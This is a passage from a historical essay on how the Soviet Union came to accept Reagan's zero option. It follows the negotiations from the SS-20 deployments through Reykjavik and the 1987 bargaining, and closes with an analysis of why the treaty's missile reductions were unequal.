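# The Soviet acceptance of the zero option and the unequal cuts of the INF Treaty

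## The missiles, the 1981 offer and the talks up to Reykjavik

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroying all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 existing weapons under the treaty and the United States scrapped 846, whereas earlier nuclear agreements had set ceilings on future growth.

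Reagan made the offer at the core of the treaty in November 1981, and Soviet leaders rejected it as propaganda. Six years later Gorbachev accepted a wider version of it, without getting the limits on American missile defence that he had demanded in return. Historians still disagree about why he accepted, and American officials disagreed at the time about how to interpret it. Both disputes go back to the missiles and to what each side had claimed about them since the 1970s.

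### The SS-20 and NATO's reply

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace two ageing missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, with the SS-20. The old missiles were inaccurate and carried one warhead each. They also burned liquid fuel and took a long time to ready, so NATO could hope to spot the preparations and strike first. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (Brookings Institution, 2012), describes the SS-20 as a solid-fuelled, fully mobile missile that carried three accurate warheads and could be concealed until the moment of launch. NATO could therefore no longer hope to strike first. With a range of 5,000 kilometres, the SS-20 could hit most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, and China, Japan and South Korea from further east, but it could not reach the American mainland. Its range was also just short of the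 5,500 kilometres at which the SALT II treaty of 1979 began to count a missile as intercontinental.

American officials at first saw little to worry about, since US strategic forces already offset the new missile. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the alarm in a lecture in London in 1977, warning that the superpowers were about to fix parity in intercontinental weapons while leaving a Soviet advantage in Europe untouched. NATO's doctrine of "flexible response" called for an answer in proportion to the attack. But NATO had nothing comparable to the SS-20 in Europe, so an American president could answer a strike on Hamburg only with intercontinental missiles, which would invite a strike on American cities. Europeans doubted that he would do it. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's introduction to a scholarly volume on the treaty,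 argues that NATO's reply had at least as much to do with this doubt about the alliance as with the Soviet threat.

It is unclear how much strategy lay behind the Soviet SS-20. Vitaly Kataev, who worked for years in the Central Committee's defence industry department, told American interviewers after the Cold War that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had made the decision among themselves, without expert advice and under considerable pressure from the missile design bureaus. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, treat this as typical of how the arms industry drove decisions with little thought for their political consequences. If that is right, NATO may have been responding to a plan to dominate Europe that did not exist in the form it feared.

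NATO responded with its "dual-track" decision of December 1979. The United States would negotiate with Moscow for the lowest possible equal levels of intermediate-range missiles, while preparing to deploy 572 new ones in Europe if the talks failed. NATO hoped that the threat of deployment would help the talks succeed and that negotiating would make European voters more willing to accept the missiles.

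The new missiles were of two kinds. The Pershing II was a single-warhead ballistic missile, a longer-range version of one the US Army already kept in West Germany, where 108 new missiles would replace 108 old ones. American officials gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, which put Moscow at the edge of its reach, while Soviet officials insisted on 2,400, which put the city well within it. Moscow and the Western peace movements estimated the flight time at five to eight minutes, and NATO at 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues trace this gap to weak Soviet early warning, which needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch. The Soviet figure was therefore a fair estimate of how long the leaders in Moscow would have had to decide. Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple", and American assurances that it lacked the range and accuracy to wipe out the Soviet leadership never persuaded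 him.

The second weapon was the ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), a naval Tomahawk that the Americans mounted on a road vehicle. It was very accurate, flew further than the Pershing II, and followed a flight path that made it hard to detect and intercept. But it was much slower, and so less useful for a surprise attack. NATO planned 116 launchers with four single-warhead missiles each, or 464 missiles in all. Since West Germany refused to be the only host, the plan also assigned cruise missiles to Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

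### Reagan's offer of November 1981

Reagan took office in January 1981 and inherited both tracks. His government settled its negotiating position quickly, only weeks before the talks. *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, an agenda by the national security adviser, Allen (1981), lists the zero option as the first item for 5 November. According to the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), the full National Security Council was to meet a week later to obtain the president's approval of a position, and talks were due to open in Geneva on 30 November. On 18 November Reagan told the National Press Club in Washington that the United States would cancel the Pershing II and the GLCM if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s.

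The exchange looked unequal, and the Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared it to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds". Moscow would give up hundreds of missiles that were ready to fire, in return for Washington giving up missiles that were not due in Europe for another two years and that large protest movements might still keep out.

The zero option is usually credited to Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense with a long record of opposing arms control agreements, but Time described the idea as originally European, and Gassert and colleagues confirm that West Germany had pressed for it all along. Perle championed it inside the government, and his superior, Caspar Weinberger, argued for it at the White House. Perle also extended the demand to every SS-20 in the Soviet Union, including those in Asia, arguing that mobile missiles aimed at China could soon be aimed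 at Europe. This change mattered a great deal later. Reagan may not have had the wider version in mind. He wrote that evening, in *Diary Entry 11/18/1981*, that he had asked Russia to join in eliminating such weapons "in Europe".

Many people close to the decision thought the 1981 offer was meant to be refused. Diplomats quoted in *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), recalled that people saw it as "impossible and ridiculous" and as an attempt to sabotage the talks. The Spectator's *The Danger of Arms Control* (March 1987) called it a "wrecking proposal". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected at the time that it was "not negotiable" and would make the United States look frivolous or dishonest, according to History News Network, which adds that Perle did not see this as a drawback. In the same article, Robert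 McFarlane, later national security adviser, gave the more detached explanation that a government had to show it was willing to do without missiles in order to win support for deploying them.

Much of this testimony comes from people who had lost the argument to Perle. But Perle himself recalled that Weinberger at first disliked the zero option because he feared that the Soviets would accept it and so keep the American missiles out of Europe. Weinberger, then, did not think the Soviets were certain to refuse. The British government had similar fears. Barton, in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies*, finds "deep misgivings" in London from the start, because Britain wanted the new missiles for their own sake.

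Reagan's motives were different. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* shows that he found nuclear weapons morally repugnant, called for their abolition about 150 times in office by one count, and regarded the zero option as a first step. In a March 1983 interview held by the Reagan Library, he said he had promised from the beginning to negotiate in good faith on any legitimate proposal. His government's conduct partly supports this, since within sixteen months of the speech it was offering an interim deal of 450 warheads on each side, with zero as the eventual goal. The offer's backers probably wanted different things from it, as Perle would have been content with a Soviet refusal while Reagan would have been delighted if the Soviets had accepted.

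### Soviet objections and the walkout of 1983

Moscow refused at once. Its negotiators first objected that the offer ignored British and French nuclear missiles, which could also reach Soviet cities and which Moscow considered available to NATO. The Americans replied that London and Paris controlled their own forces and were not party to the talks. Each side stood to gain from its position, because counting the British and French missiles on the Western side would leave little or no room for American ones under an equal ceiling. In July 1980, however, Soviet leaders had told Schmidt that these forces would stay out of the negotiation.

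The Soviet delegation also denied that there was an imbalance to correct. It argued that the two sides in Europe were already roughly equal if aircraft were counted as well as missiles, and that new American weapons would upset the balance. It proposed that each side cut to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe by 1985 and to 300 by 1990, with British and French systems counted in the Western total. It maintained that the SS-20s in Asia did not concern NATO. A paper in the files of the White House's Soviet specialist, now in the Reagan Library, lists these arguments along with the charge that the zero option amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The paper advised the United States to keep its position, because a new American proposal would look like an admission that the zero option had never been serious.

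The two chief negotiators tried to bypass their instructions. On a walk in the woods in mid-1982, Paul Nitze suggested to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, that each side keep 75 launchers in Europe, with no Pershing IIs and no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia. A GLCM launcher carried four warheads and an SS-20 carried three, so the Americans would have had 300 warheads in Europe to the Soviets' 225. The Pentagon objected to giving up its ballistic missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Moscow showed no interest.

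In the autumn of 1983 the Soviets proposed what they called "equal reductions". They would remove 572 warheads if the Americans dropped their plan to deploy 572. Two years earlier the Soviets had complained about trading real missiles for planned ones, but now they were offering that trade, warhead for warhead. They still would not accept a low, equal final level, because they would have had to destroy far more than the Americans to reach it.

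Bohlen and colleagues write that most analysts concluded Moscow had never seriously sought a settlement in these years and was counting on European protesters to stop the deployment. If so, it miscalculated, because the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the INF talks, and Moscow also broke off the parallel talks on strategic weapons.

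### Missile defence, the January 1986 plan and Reykjavik

By then the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had become a new obstacle. Reagan (1983) had announced the decision to pursue it in *Address on Defense* on 23 March 1983, saying it offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". SDI was a research programme into ways of shooting down ballistic missiles, with lasers in space as the best-known idea. Nuclear peace was supposed to rest on "mutual assured destruction", under which neither side would attack because neither could stop the other from hitting back. To preserve that condition, the two governments had agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 not to build nationwide defences. Even an imperfect shield could make an American first strike thinkable if it could stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Gorbachev repeatedly told Reagan that he feared SDI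 as a first-strike weapon. Reagan thought this absurd, and offered to share the technology so that both sides could give up their missiles. Several of his advisers hoped to trade SDI for Soviet cuts, but he refused.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power, with three parallel groups on INF, strategic weapons and space defences. Moscow then changed its position several times on whether it would settle INF without also settling space defences. Maynard Glitman, who had succeeded Nitze as the chief American INF negotiator, described these changes in an oral history for ADST. The Soviets first linked INF to SDI. In October 1985, on a visit to Paris, Gorbachev suggested that a separate INF agreement was possible. He restored the link in January 1986 and dropped it again in February, during a visit by Senator Edward Kennedy.

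On the Paris trip Gorbachev also declared the British and French forces "off the ledger". Bohlen and colleagues think he dropped the old demand for compensation then, while Gassert and colleagues date the change to 1986. Glitman's account suggests why the dates differ. He heard the change confirmed in the negotiations only in August 1986, when a Soviet general asked him whether Washington could accept 100 missiles in Europe and assured him that British and French weapons would not be counted.

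The January 1986 statement, the most ambitious of these moves, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic arsenals and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their nuclear forces, and all nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons and stop nuclear testing. In the final stage, from 1995, they would eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons. Throughout, the superpowers would have to observe the ABM Treaty strictly and keep weapons out of space.

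Savranskaya and Blanton show that the plan came from the Soviet General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, not from the reformers around Gorbachev. Its history resembles that of Reagan's zero option. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it and expected to score propaganda points. Another general recalled that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev, however, seems to have meant it. He had met Reagan in Geneva and found that the president really did want to abolish nuclear weapons. He also saw that he could commit his own generals to deep cuts by adopting a text they had written.

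Most officials in Washington suspected that the initiative was a stunt. A document in the National Security Archive's collection, apparently a government analysis from those weeks, calls it partly propaganda and partly an attempt to put the United States "at a tactical disadvantage" as talks resumed. Reagan disagreed with those who wanted to dismiss it. "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them," he wrote in his diary on 3 February, after proposing to accept the goal and start on the details. But his formal reply took up only the INF portion. In April Gorbachev complained to visiting congressmen. If the initiative was propaganda, he asked, "why not catch Gorbachev at his word"?

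The two men met again at Reykjavik, in Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep 100 in its Asian territory, and the United States could keep 100 on its own soil. (Bohlen and colleagues count the 100 as launchers at Reykjavik but as warheads in the American draft treaty of March 1987.) Glitman, whose job required him to know the terms, also remembered zero in Europe and 100 elsewhere. Moscow had accepted most of the zero option, but not Perle's extension of it to Asia. The two sides did not agree to eliminate the last Asian missiles, or to ban shorter-range missiles (those of 500 to 1,000 kilometres) worldwide, until 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton therefore go too far when they call the offer in effect "a complete acceptance" of the zero option. A short official history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces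 Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, also goes too far when it places the elimination of shorter-range missiles at this meeting.

The Soviet Union had also made INF, strategic weapons and missile defence a single package, with no agreement on any of them unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. The Soviet defence ministry had agreed to the INF terms only on that condition. Reagan would not limit SDI, and the summit ended without a deal. Four months later, on 28 February 1987, Gorbachev separated INF from the package.

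### Three readings of a concession

Many officials in Washington had thought that no Soviet leader could accept the 1981 terms, so when one began to accept them, the acceptance was hard to interpret. The officials had to suppose that he was in worse trouble than they knew, that there was a catch, or that he no longer wanted what his predecessors had wanted.

On the weakness reading, Moscow had to concede because the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race and protests had failed to remove the Pershing IIs already in place. This implies that Washington should keep up the pressure, offer nothing in return for concessions that are coming anyway, and wait for the next one. Fischer finds the underlying assumption throughout Reagan's first administration, whose officials believed that the Kremlin would make concessions only to a strong and determined adversary. She considers them mistaken,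 because Soviet leaders had their own military, strategic and financial reasons for wanting to end the arms race. But the financial reason is very close to the weakness reading's claim that the Soviet economy could not sustain the arms race.

Glitman took the tactical reading, which holds that Moscow gave way to gain time or to divide NATO while its aims stayed the same. He called Gorbachev's initiatives "a war of maneuver" and thought that the Soviet leader "hadn't given up the objective" of drawing Western Europe away from the United States. An American official whom the broadcaster WGBH interviewed was likewise convinced that the Soviet move towards zero at Reykjavik was part of a strategy to capture SDI. Someone who reads concessions this way could still accept them, but would advise Washington to sign only terms that would be worth having even if Soviet aims had not changed, which means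 equal limits everywhere and strict inspection. He would also advise it to protect SDI and stay close to the allies in the meantime.

On the sincerity reading, Moscow conceded because its aims had changed, so Washington should answer restraint with restraint. If Washington instead took the concession and demanded another, it would help those in Moscow who said that Gorbachev was giving things away for nothing. Savranskaya and Blanton come closest to this view when they describe the road to the treaty as a story of "nuclear learning and the building of trust".

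A concession can be both sincere and the result of weakness, though people often treat evidence of weakness as evidence against sincerity. Weakness concerns the cause of a concession and sincerity the intention behind it, and a government that runs short of money may, partly for that reason, come to want different things. Anatoly Chernyaev, one of Gorbachev's close aides, wrote in his diary on 18 January 1986 that his leader seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, having recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". In the next sentence he added that the country could not revive until it was free of the burden of the arms race. Chernyaev saw no tension between this economic need and the changed view of the adversary. Weakness fits just as well with the tactical reading, since a government in difficulty has good reason to play for time. The tactical and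 sincere readings do exclude each other, but Washington could learn very little from the state of the Soviet economy about which was correct.

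## The negotiating record: Soviet and American moves in 1987

The bargaining of 1987 is better evidence than the Soviet economy because it shows what each side was willing to concede. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) follows it step by step. The agency's staff wrote the paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee while the treaty awaited ratification, and credited the outcome mainly to "US persistence and Alliance solidarity". They had good reason to present the treaty as an American victory, so their account is most believable where it describes American concessions.

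### The statement of 28 February

Gorbachev announced through TASS that he would sign a separate agreement to eliminate both sides' intermediate-range missiles in Europe within five years. He no longer required limits on SDI and asked for nothing in their place. Reagan said the statement removed "a serious obstacle". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted at least three earlier times when Moscow had linked or delinked INF, so American negotiators had some reason to wonder how long this change would last, but Moscow did not change its position on linkage again.

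In the same statement, Gorbachev withdrew a concession the Soviets had made at Reykjavik, where they had agreed that a first treaty would also restrain shorter-range missiles, those of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. He now wanted to leave these to separate talks. He promised only that once a treaty was concluded he would withdraw the SS-12s, shorter-range missiles that Moscow had moved into East Germany and Czechoslovakia after the walkout of 1983. The Americans objected that such missiles, placed far enough forward, could hit many of the SS-20's targets. A treaty that left them out would let Moscow scrap its SS-20s and still threaten Western Europe by building up shorter-range missiles.

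At Reykjavik, Moscow had offered to freeze shorter-range missiles at existing levels, which would have left the Soviet Union with about 135 and the United States with none. Washington wanted the right to match whatever number the Soviets kept. It included that demand in the draft treaty it presented in Geneva on 4 March, along with the Reykjavik ceiling of 100 intermediate-range warheads on each side, all outside Europe. Washington offered nothing new in response to the delinking.

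### Shultz in Moscow

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, was in Moscow from 13 to 16 April. The Soviets now offered to destroy the missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia instead of withdrawing them, and to remove all shorter-range missiles from Europe within a year. Shultz wanted limits that applied worldwide and covered a newer missile, the SS-23. He also insisted on the American right to match the number of shorter-range missiles the Soviets kept. Gorbachev could not see why the Americans needed a right to build a kind of missile he was ready to abolish. Shultz replied "I'm weeping for you" to Gorbachev's repeated complaints that the Americans were extracting concessions and not treating the Soviet Union as a great power.

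Late on 14 April, Shultz summed up the day for the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz said they had agreed that the treaty would restrain the SS-12 and SS-23, that the limits would be global, and that the United States could match the Soviet number. They still had to settle that number. Gorbachev had proposed zero, Shultz said, and "The U.S. owed an answer." A Soviet deputy minister objected that not all of these points were settled, but Shevardnadze agreed that the shorter-range missiles were the main outstanding question.

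In April 1987, Washington had no position on Gorbachev's offer. It had demanded equality and he had offered equality at zero, but Shultz could not accept without consulting the allies. Three weeks later, Reagan still told his negotiators in his instructions that Washington was "currently examining the Soviet proposal".

The National Security Archive (2019), which has published the Soviet record of the meeting with Gorbachev, argues that on 14 April he went further and also accepted the elimination of intermediate-range missiles worldwide, including those in Asia, and that Shultz failed to notice. This is hard to reconcile with what followed. That same evening Shultz told Shevardnadze that a global zero would be desirable, partly because it would be easier to verify, and Shevardnadze answered with the old formula of none in Europe and 100 warheads in Asia. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April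 also kept the 100 warheads. Gorbachev may have suggested the idea, but his negotiators did not act on it. On 16 April Shevardnadze told the Politburo that the Americans wanted "to keep 100 units" and opposed a global zero, although he had heard Shultz express the opposite preference two days before.

### The Oka

The Soviet army was proud of the SS-23, a new and highly mobile missile it called the Oka. Soviet crews had tested it only to 400 kilometres, 100 kilometres below the floor of the shorter-range category, so by that measure the treaty did not apply to it. Shevardnadze nevertheless agreed in principle on 13 April to include shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day. Shultz had warned that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe if Moscow did not count the Oka. The Soviet Union gave up 239 Okas under the treaty.

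Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, would normally have attended any discussion of INF. In a memoir that Savranskaya and Blanton draw on, he and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko wrote that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately left him out of the INF discussion with Shultz on 14 April. He joined the meeting after the concession, when the talk had turned to strategic weapons, and nobody told him what he had missed. The next day's press coverage gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later used this against his critics, telling them to ask the marshal, who "sat next to the General Secretary". Savranskaya and Blanton checked the transcripts and found that Akhromeyev had been absent whenever the shorter-range missiles came up. Gorbachev does not seem to have told the Politburo about the concession either. In his report of 16 April he described the conversation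 with Shultz as "good but empty".

The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime" in the Central Committee building. He lost his post at the end of May, after Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a Cessna through Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to remove several senior officers who opposed the treaty. Others kept raising the issue of the Oka through the summer and autumn despite threats of party discipline, and gave up only about a week before the Washington summit.

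A Soviet document of October 1987, preserved among Vitaly Kataev's papers, complicates the account of the Oka as a pure concession, a legal weapon that Gorbachev gave up against the advice of his own military. On 16 October, six days before Shultz returned to Moscow, the senior officials who prepared Soviet arms control decisions met to consider whether to give the Americans the missile's real range. Akhromeyev presented the item. The attached note put the Oka's capability at up to 600 kilometres, with a modification known as the Oka-U. The note advised against telling the Americans and favoured continuing to declare 400. Since the missile was lost in any case, it suggested lowering the minimum range for the whole category to 400 kilometres, which would also have covered the Lance-2, an improved American battlefield missile. The minimum stayed at 500.

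If the note was right, the Oka (SS-23) was never clearly outside the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defines shorter-range missiles by how far they can fly, and a missile that needed only a modification to reach 600 kilometres would have been an obvious way round a limit at 500. The Americans had assumed something similar for a while, and in October 1986 they proposed a category of shorter-range missiles that began with the SS-23. The Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 set the floor at 500 kilometres and included the SS-23 anyway, which makes little sense if the missile could fly only 400. Gorbachev therefore also closed a loophole when he gave up the missile.

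Gorbachev still faced real anger at home over the concession, because most officers believed he had surrendered a weapon he was entitled to keep. Only a small circle of commanders and designers knew that the missile could exceed its tested range, and it is unclear whether any of the 239 missiles was an Oka-U. The concession was generous on Soviet figures, but on American figures Moscow was only agreeing to count a missile that belonged in the treaty anyway. An American official who believed his own side's figures would have seen little sign of goodwill in it.

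### NATO and the second zero

Shultz flew from Moscow to Brussels to brief the allies. They had sought limits on Soviet shorter-range missiles for years, but many disliked the prospect of eliminating the whole category. Time's *Now Super Zero* quotes the Italian foreign minister, Giulio Andreotti, on the "fear of global denuclearization without adequate countermeasures", although his government supported the new approach. His Canadian colleague, Joe Clark, saw differences "between Europe and Europe" as well as between Europe and the United States. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, NATO could either deploy shorter-range missiles of its own or press for the elimination of all such missiles. Washington and its allies ruled out leaving the matter for later. Margaret Thatcher was the most doubtful of the leaders about a second zero and Chancellor Helmut Kohl the most favourable,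 according to the National Security Archive.

NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the second zero on 12 June, and the United States formally proposed it in Geneva on 16 June. The elimination had to be global, verifiable and part of the INF treaty, and it had to include the SS-12 and SS-23. The ministers also called on Moscow to give up the last SS-20s in Asia.

This was the answer Shultz had owed since April. By giving it, Washington gave up the right it had claimed to match the Soviets in a category where it had no missiles deployed. That right had some practical value because the Americans had kept open the possibility of converting Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing IB. After the allies had agreed to the second zero, the Pentagon proposed converting the missiles and giving them to West Germany. A treaty limited to American and Soviet missiles would not have covered them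 there, so the Pershing IIs would have stayed in West Germany in converted form.

### A lunch in Geneva and an interview in July

On 17 June General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet defence ministry had lunch in Geneva with Maynard Glitman, the chief American INF negotiator. Glitman had already asked Chervov's colleague Aleksei Obukhov whether Moscow might accept a global zero. Chervov offered to take home a proposal that the Soviet Union give up all its intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, in Asia as well as Europe, if the United States destroyed its own missiles and launchers rather than converting them. After consulting Washington, Glitman replied informally that if Moscow proposed a global double zero, the United States would consider destroying its missiles, without converting any or transferring any to a third party.

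Chervov, who had helped write the General Staff's 1986 abolition plan, was proposing a much larger exchange, this time with concessions in return. This suggests that the military men who resented the loss of the Oka were not simply acting under pressure from Gorbachev, since the proposal came from one of their own.

Gorbachev announced the global double zero on 22 July, in written answers to the Indonesian newspaper *Merdeka*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* noted that he presented it as a favour to Asian countries rather than as the adoption of an American position. He did not ask the United States to withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea, the Philippines or Diego Garcia, although he hoped their number would not grow. As the headline suggests, this looked to newspaper readers like another Soviet retreat.

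The Soviet delegation confirmed the offer in Geneva the next day, with conditions. Both sides would have to give up conversion and new types of missile, and cut by equal percentages at each stage. The Soviets also wanted changes to the inspection rules and the elimination of the American warheads on West Germany's own missiles. On 28 July the United States presented a proposal that banned both conversion and the transfer of existing missiles to third parties. It had made both promises privately, through Glitman, before Gorbachev spoke.

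The step was therefore an uneven exchange. Moscow gave up the right to 100 warheads in Asia, or about 33 SS-20s, together with its whole shorter-range force. In return, the Americans ruled out the means by which the Pershing II might have survived. They also lost their own right to 100 warheads, which they had insisted on being free to station in Alaska, within reach of Soviet territory. Moscow had objected to the Alaskan option since the previous autumn, and keeping its missiles in Asia would have meant accepting it.

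### Kohl and the German Pershings

West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, an older shorter-range type, while the United States controlled their nuclear warheads. The Soviets did not mention these warheads during Shultz's April visit and first demanded their inclusion in the draft treaty of 27 April. The Americans immediately refused. They said a bilateral treaty could not cover an ally's weapons or American cooperation with that ally, the same principle that had kept British and French forces out of the talks. An official who held the tactical reading could cite this episode as support, because Moscow had introduced a late demand that Washington could not openly grant, and Bonn would come under pressure if the treaty stalled over it.

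Kohl broke the deadlock on 26 August by announcing that West Germany would dismantle the missiles instead of modernising them, provided that the two superpowers concluded a treaty based on the global double zero and carried it out in full. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had privately pleaded with Kohl to do this.

Gorbachev accepted both zeros while the question of the German missiles was still open, and Kohl offered to eliminate them five weeks later. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Security Archive both date Kohl's announcement to 26 August. Savranskaya and Blanton put his decision before the Politburo meeting of 9 July, at which Gorbachev presented the global double zero, which would make Gorbachev's move a response to a Western concession. But Gorbachev was still demanding the elimination of the German missiles on 22 July, which he would hardly have done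 if Kohl had already offered it.

Kohl's promise covered the missiles, but the warheads belonged to the United States. When Washington would not commit in writing to destroying them, the Soviets suspected that it was backing out. On 5 September the National Security Council staff proposed that the United States continue refusing to negotiate about an ally's weapons, but assure Moscow that it would not use the warheads in any other form.

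Shevardnadze came to Washington on 15 September, and within three days the two governments had agreed in principle to conclude the treaty. They also agreed that once West Germany had ended the cooperation programme by its own decision, the United States would withdraw the re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads on their way down, and destroy them by the procedures the treaty laid down for its own missiles. In October the negotiators agreed that both superpowers would finish destroying their intermediate-range missiles fifteen days before the end of a three-year period, and that the United States would destroy the German re-entry vehicles in those last fifteen days.

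In practice the Americans had bargained over German weapons, and the treaty's protocol on elimination contains the terms, but the formula allowed them to say that they had not. The Soviets had wanted the nuclear warheads destroyed, but the Americans agreed only to destroy the casings after removing the nuclear devices and the guidance systems. Soviet negotiators tried to reopen the point in October and then settled for the September terms.

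### The missing date and the signing

By 22 October, when Shultz was back in Moscow, a senior American official had told reporters he expected to settle the treaty before the delegation left. The Los Angeles Times' *Final Agreement on Arms Pact Expected Today* described the work as virtually complete. The ministers had intended to set a summit date at this meeting.

Gorbachev began his meeting with Shultz on the 23rd warmly. In the Digital Archive's *Minutes of a Conversation* (1987), he welcomes relations that are "becoming dynamic". But he wanted more from the summit than an INF treaty. He asked Shultz to help draft the main provisions of an agreement to halve strategic weapons, so that he and Reagan could approve them in Washington. He also offered movement on Soviet heavy missiles and on SDI testing. Shultz preferred to leave the details to the Geneva delegations. Gorbachev called Shultz's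 position "foggy" and complained that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". Shultz went home without a date for the summit.

If Gorbachev meant to use the summit as leverage, he held out for only five days before writing to Reagan to propose holding it in the first ten days of December. He repeated his hopes for the strategic agreement and asked for a direct channel between the ambassadors to settle how long both sides would stay in the ABM Treaty. Moscow wanted ten years, and Shultz had not agreed. Shevardnadze delivered the letter on 30 October, and Reagan announced the summit the same day. This episode fits the weakness reading better than any other that year, because Gorbachev withheld a summit the Americans wanted and then agreed to it without getting anything in return.

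The Soviets handed over the last of their missile data on 2 December. Reagan spoke in the East Room of the White House at 1:45 p.m. on 8 December, and he and Gorbachev then signed the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989*. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Nancy Reagan's astrologer had chosen the hour. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, describe a cheerful president who called the idea behind the treaty "disarmingly simple" and took credit for thinking of it six years earlier. Gorbachev said it was "too early" to hand out laurels.

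### What the United States conceded

Both sides made concessions in 1987. The Americans gave way on the right to match, the option of conversion and the warheads on the German missiles, and on several other matters in the last months.

One dispute was over the order in which the two sides would destroy their missiles. Because the Soviet Union had far more, Washington wanted Moscow to come down to the American level before the United States destroyed any. Moscow wanted both sides to start at once and cut by equal percentages over five years, which would have preserved its lead until the end. They settled on the American figure of three years, with equal levels after 29 months. In exchange, the United States agreed to take part in the reductions from the beginning, but reserved the right to keep some Pershings until the final stage.

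Missiles without nuclear warheads were another issue. The Soviet draft of April defined the missiles to be limited without distinguishing nuclear from conventional ones, so it covered every ground-launched missile in the range. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to keep some conventionally armed missiles, but Reagan overruled him in September.

Washington also withdrew its demand to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, but this was hardly a concession, because American officials had realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to sensitive and privately owned facilities in the United States. The Americans also gave up little when they agreed, in the last week of October, to scrap their own Pershing IAs, since none was deployed and the Soviets agreed in the same week to scrap all their ageing SS-5s.

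In most of these concessions, the United States gave up an option to build, convert or move missiles. The Soviet Union gave up deployed weapons and dropped the condition on SDI over which Gorbachev had let the Reykjavik summit fail. Reagan offered nothing on SDI in return, and in September he again sided with Weinberger against any flexibility on it. By 1987, 316 of the missiles that Reagan had offered to cancel in 1981 were in Europe, by the Los Angeles Times' count, so the United States gave up more under the zero option than it would have then. But Reagan had promised to give up these missiles six years earlier, so this was not a new concession.

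The option of conversion still mattered to Soviet leaders, who had worried about the Pershing II more than any other weapon in the talks. Without a ban on conversion, the missile could have stayed in West Germany with a shorter range and under German ownership. Chervov made the ban a condition of the global double zero, and the Americans accepted it.

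## The treaty's figures: how unequal the reductions were

The Soviet Union destroyed about 2.2 missiles for every American one, exactly 1,000 more in total. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, gives the totals by type. The Soviet Union gave up 889 intermediate-range missiles: 654 SS-20s, 149 SS-4s, 6 SS-5s and 80 SSC-X-4s, a cruise missile it had tested but never deployed. The United States gave up 677, made up of 234 Pershing IIs and 443 GLCMs. Reagan's 1981 offer had covered only this class, in which the gap was 212 missiles. The other 788, nearly four-fifths of the difference, came from the shorter-range class, in which the Soviet Union scrapped 957 SS-12s and SS-23s and the United States scrapped 169 Pershing IAs. Gorbachev himself had proposed eliminating this class, the "second zero".

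### How the ratio changes with the measure

Many of these missiles were in storage. When they signed the treaty, the two governments exchanged lists of everything it covered as of 1 November 1987. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* shows that the deployed intermediate-range forces were almost the same size, with 470 Soviet missiles and 429 American. (The totals on these lists differ slightly from the numbers destroyed because both governments updated them in June 1988.) The American figure includes 47 spares, which partly explains why it is higher than the 316 missiles the press had counted. The Soviet force consisted of 405 SS-20s and 65 older SS-4s. Moscow kept 162 of the SS-20s, with 486 warheads, at bases east of the Urals. It had already agreed at Reykjavik to cut these to 100 warheads, so the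 global zero of July 1987 added only the last fifth of its Asian force to the reductions.

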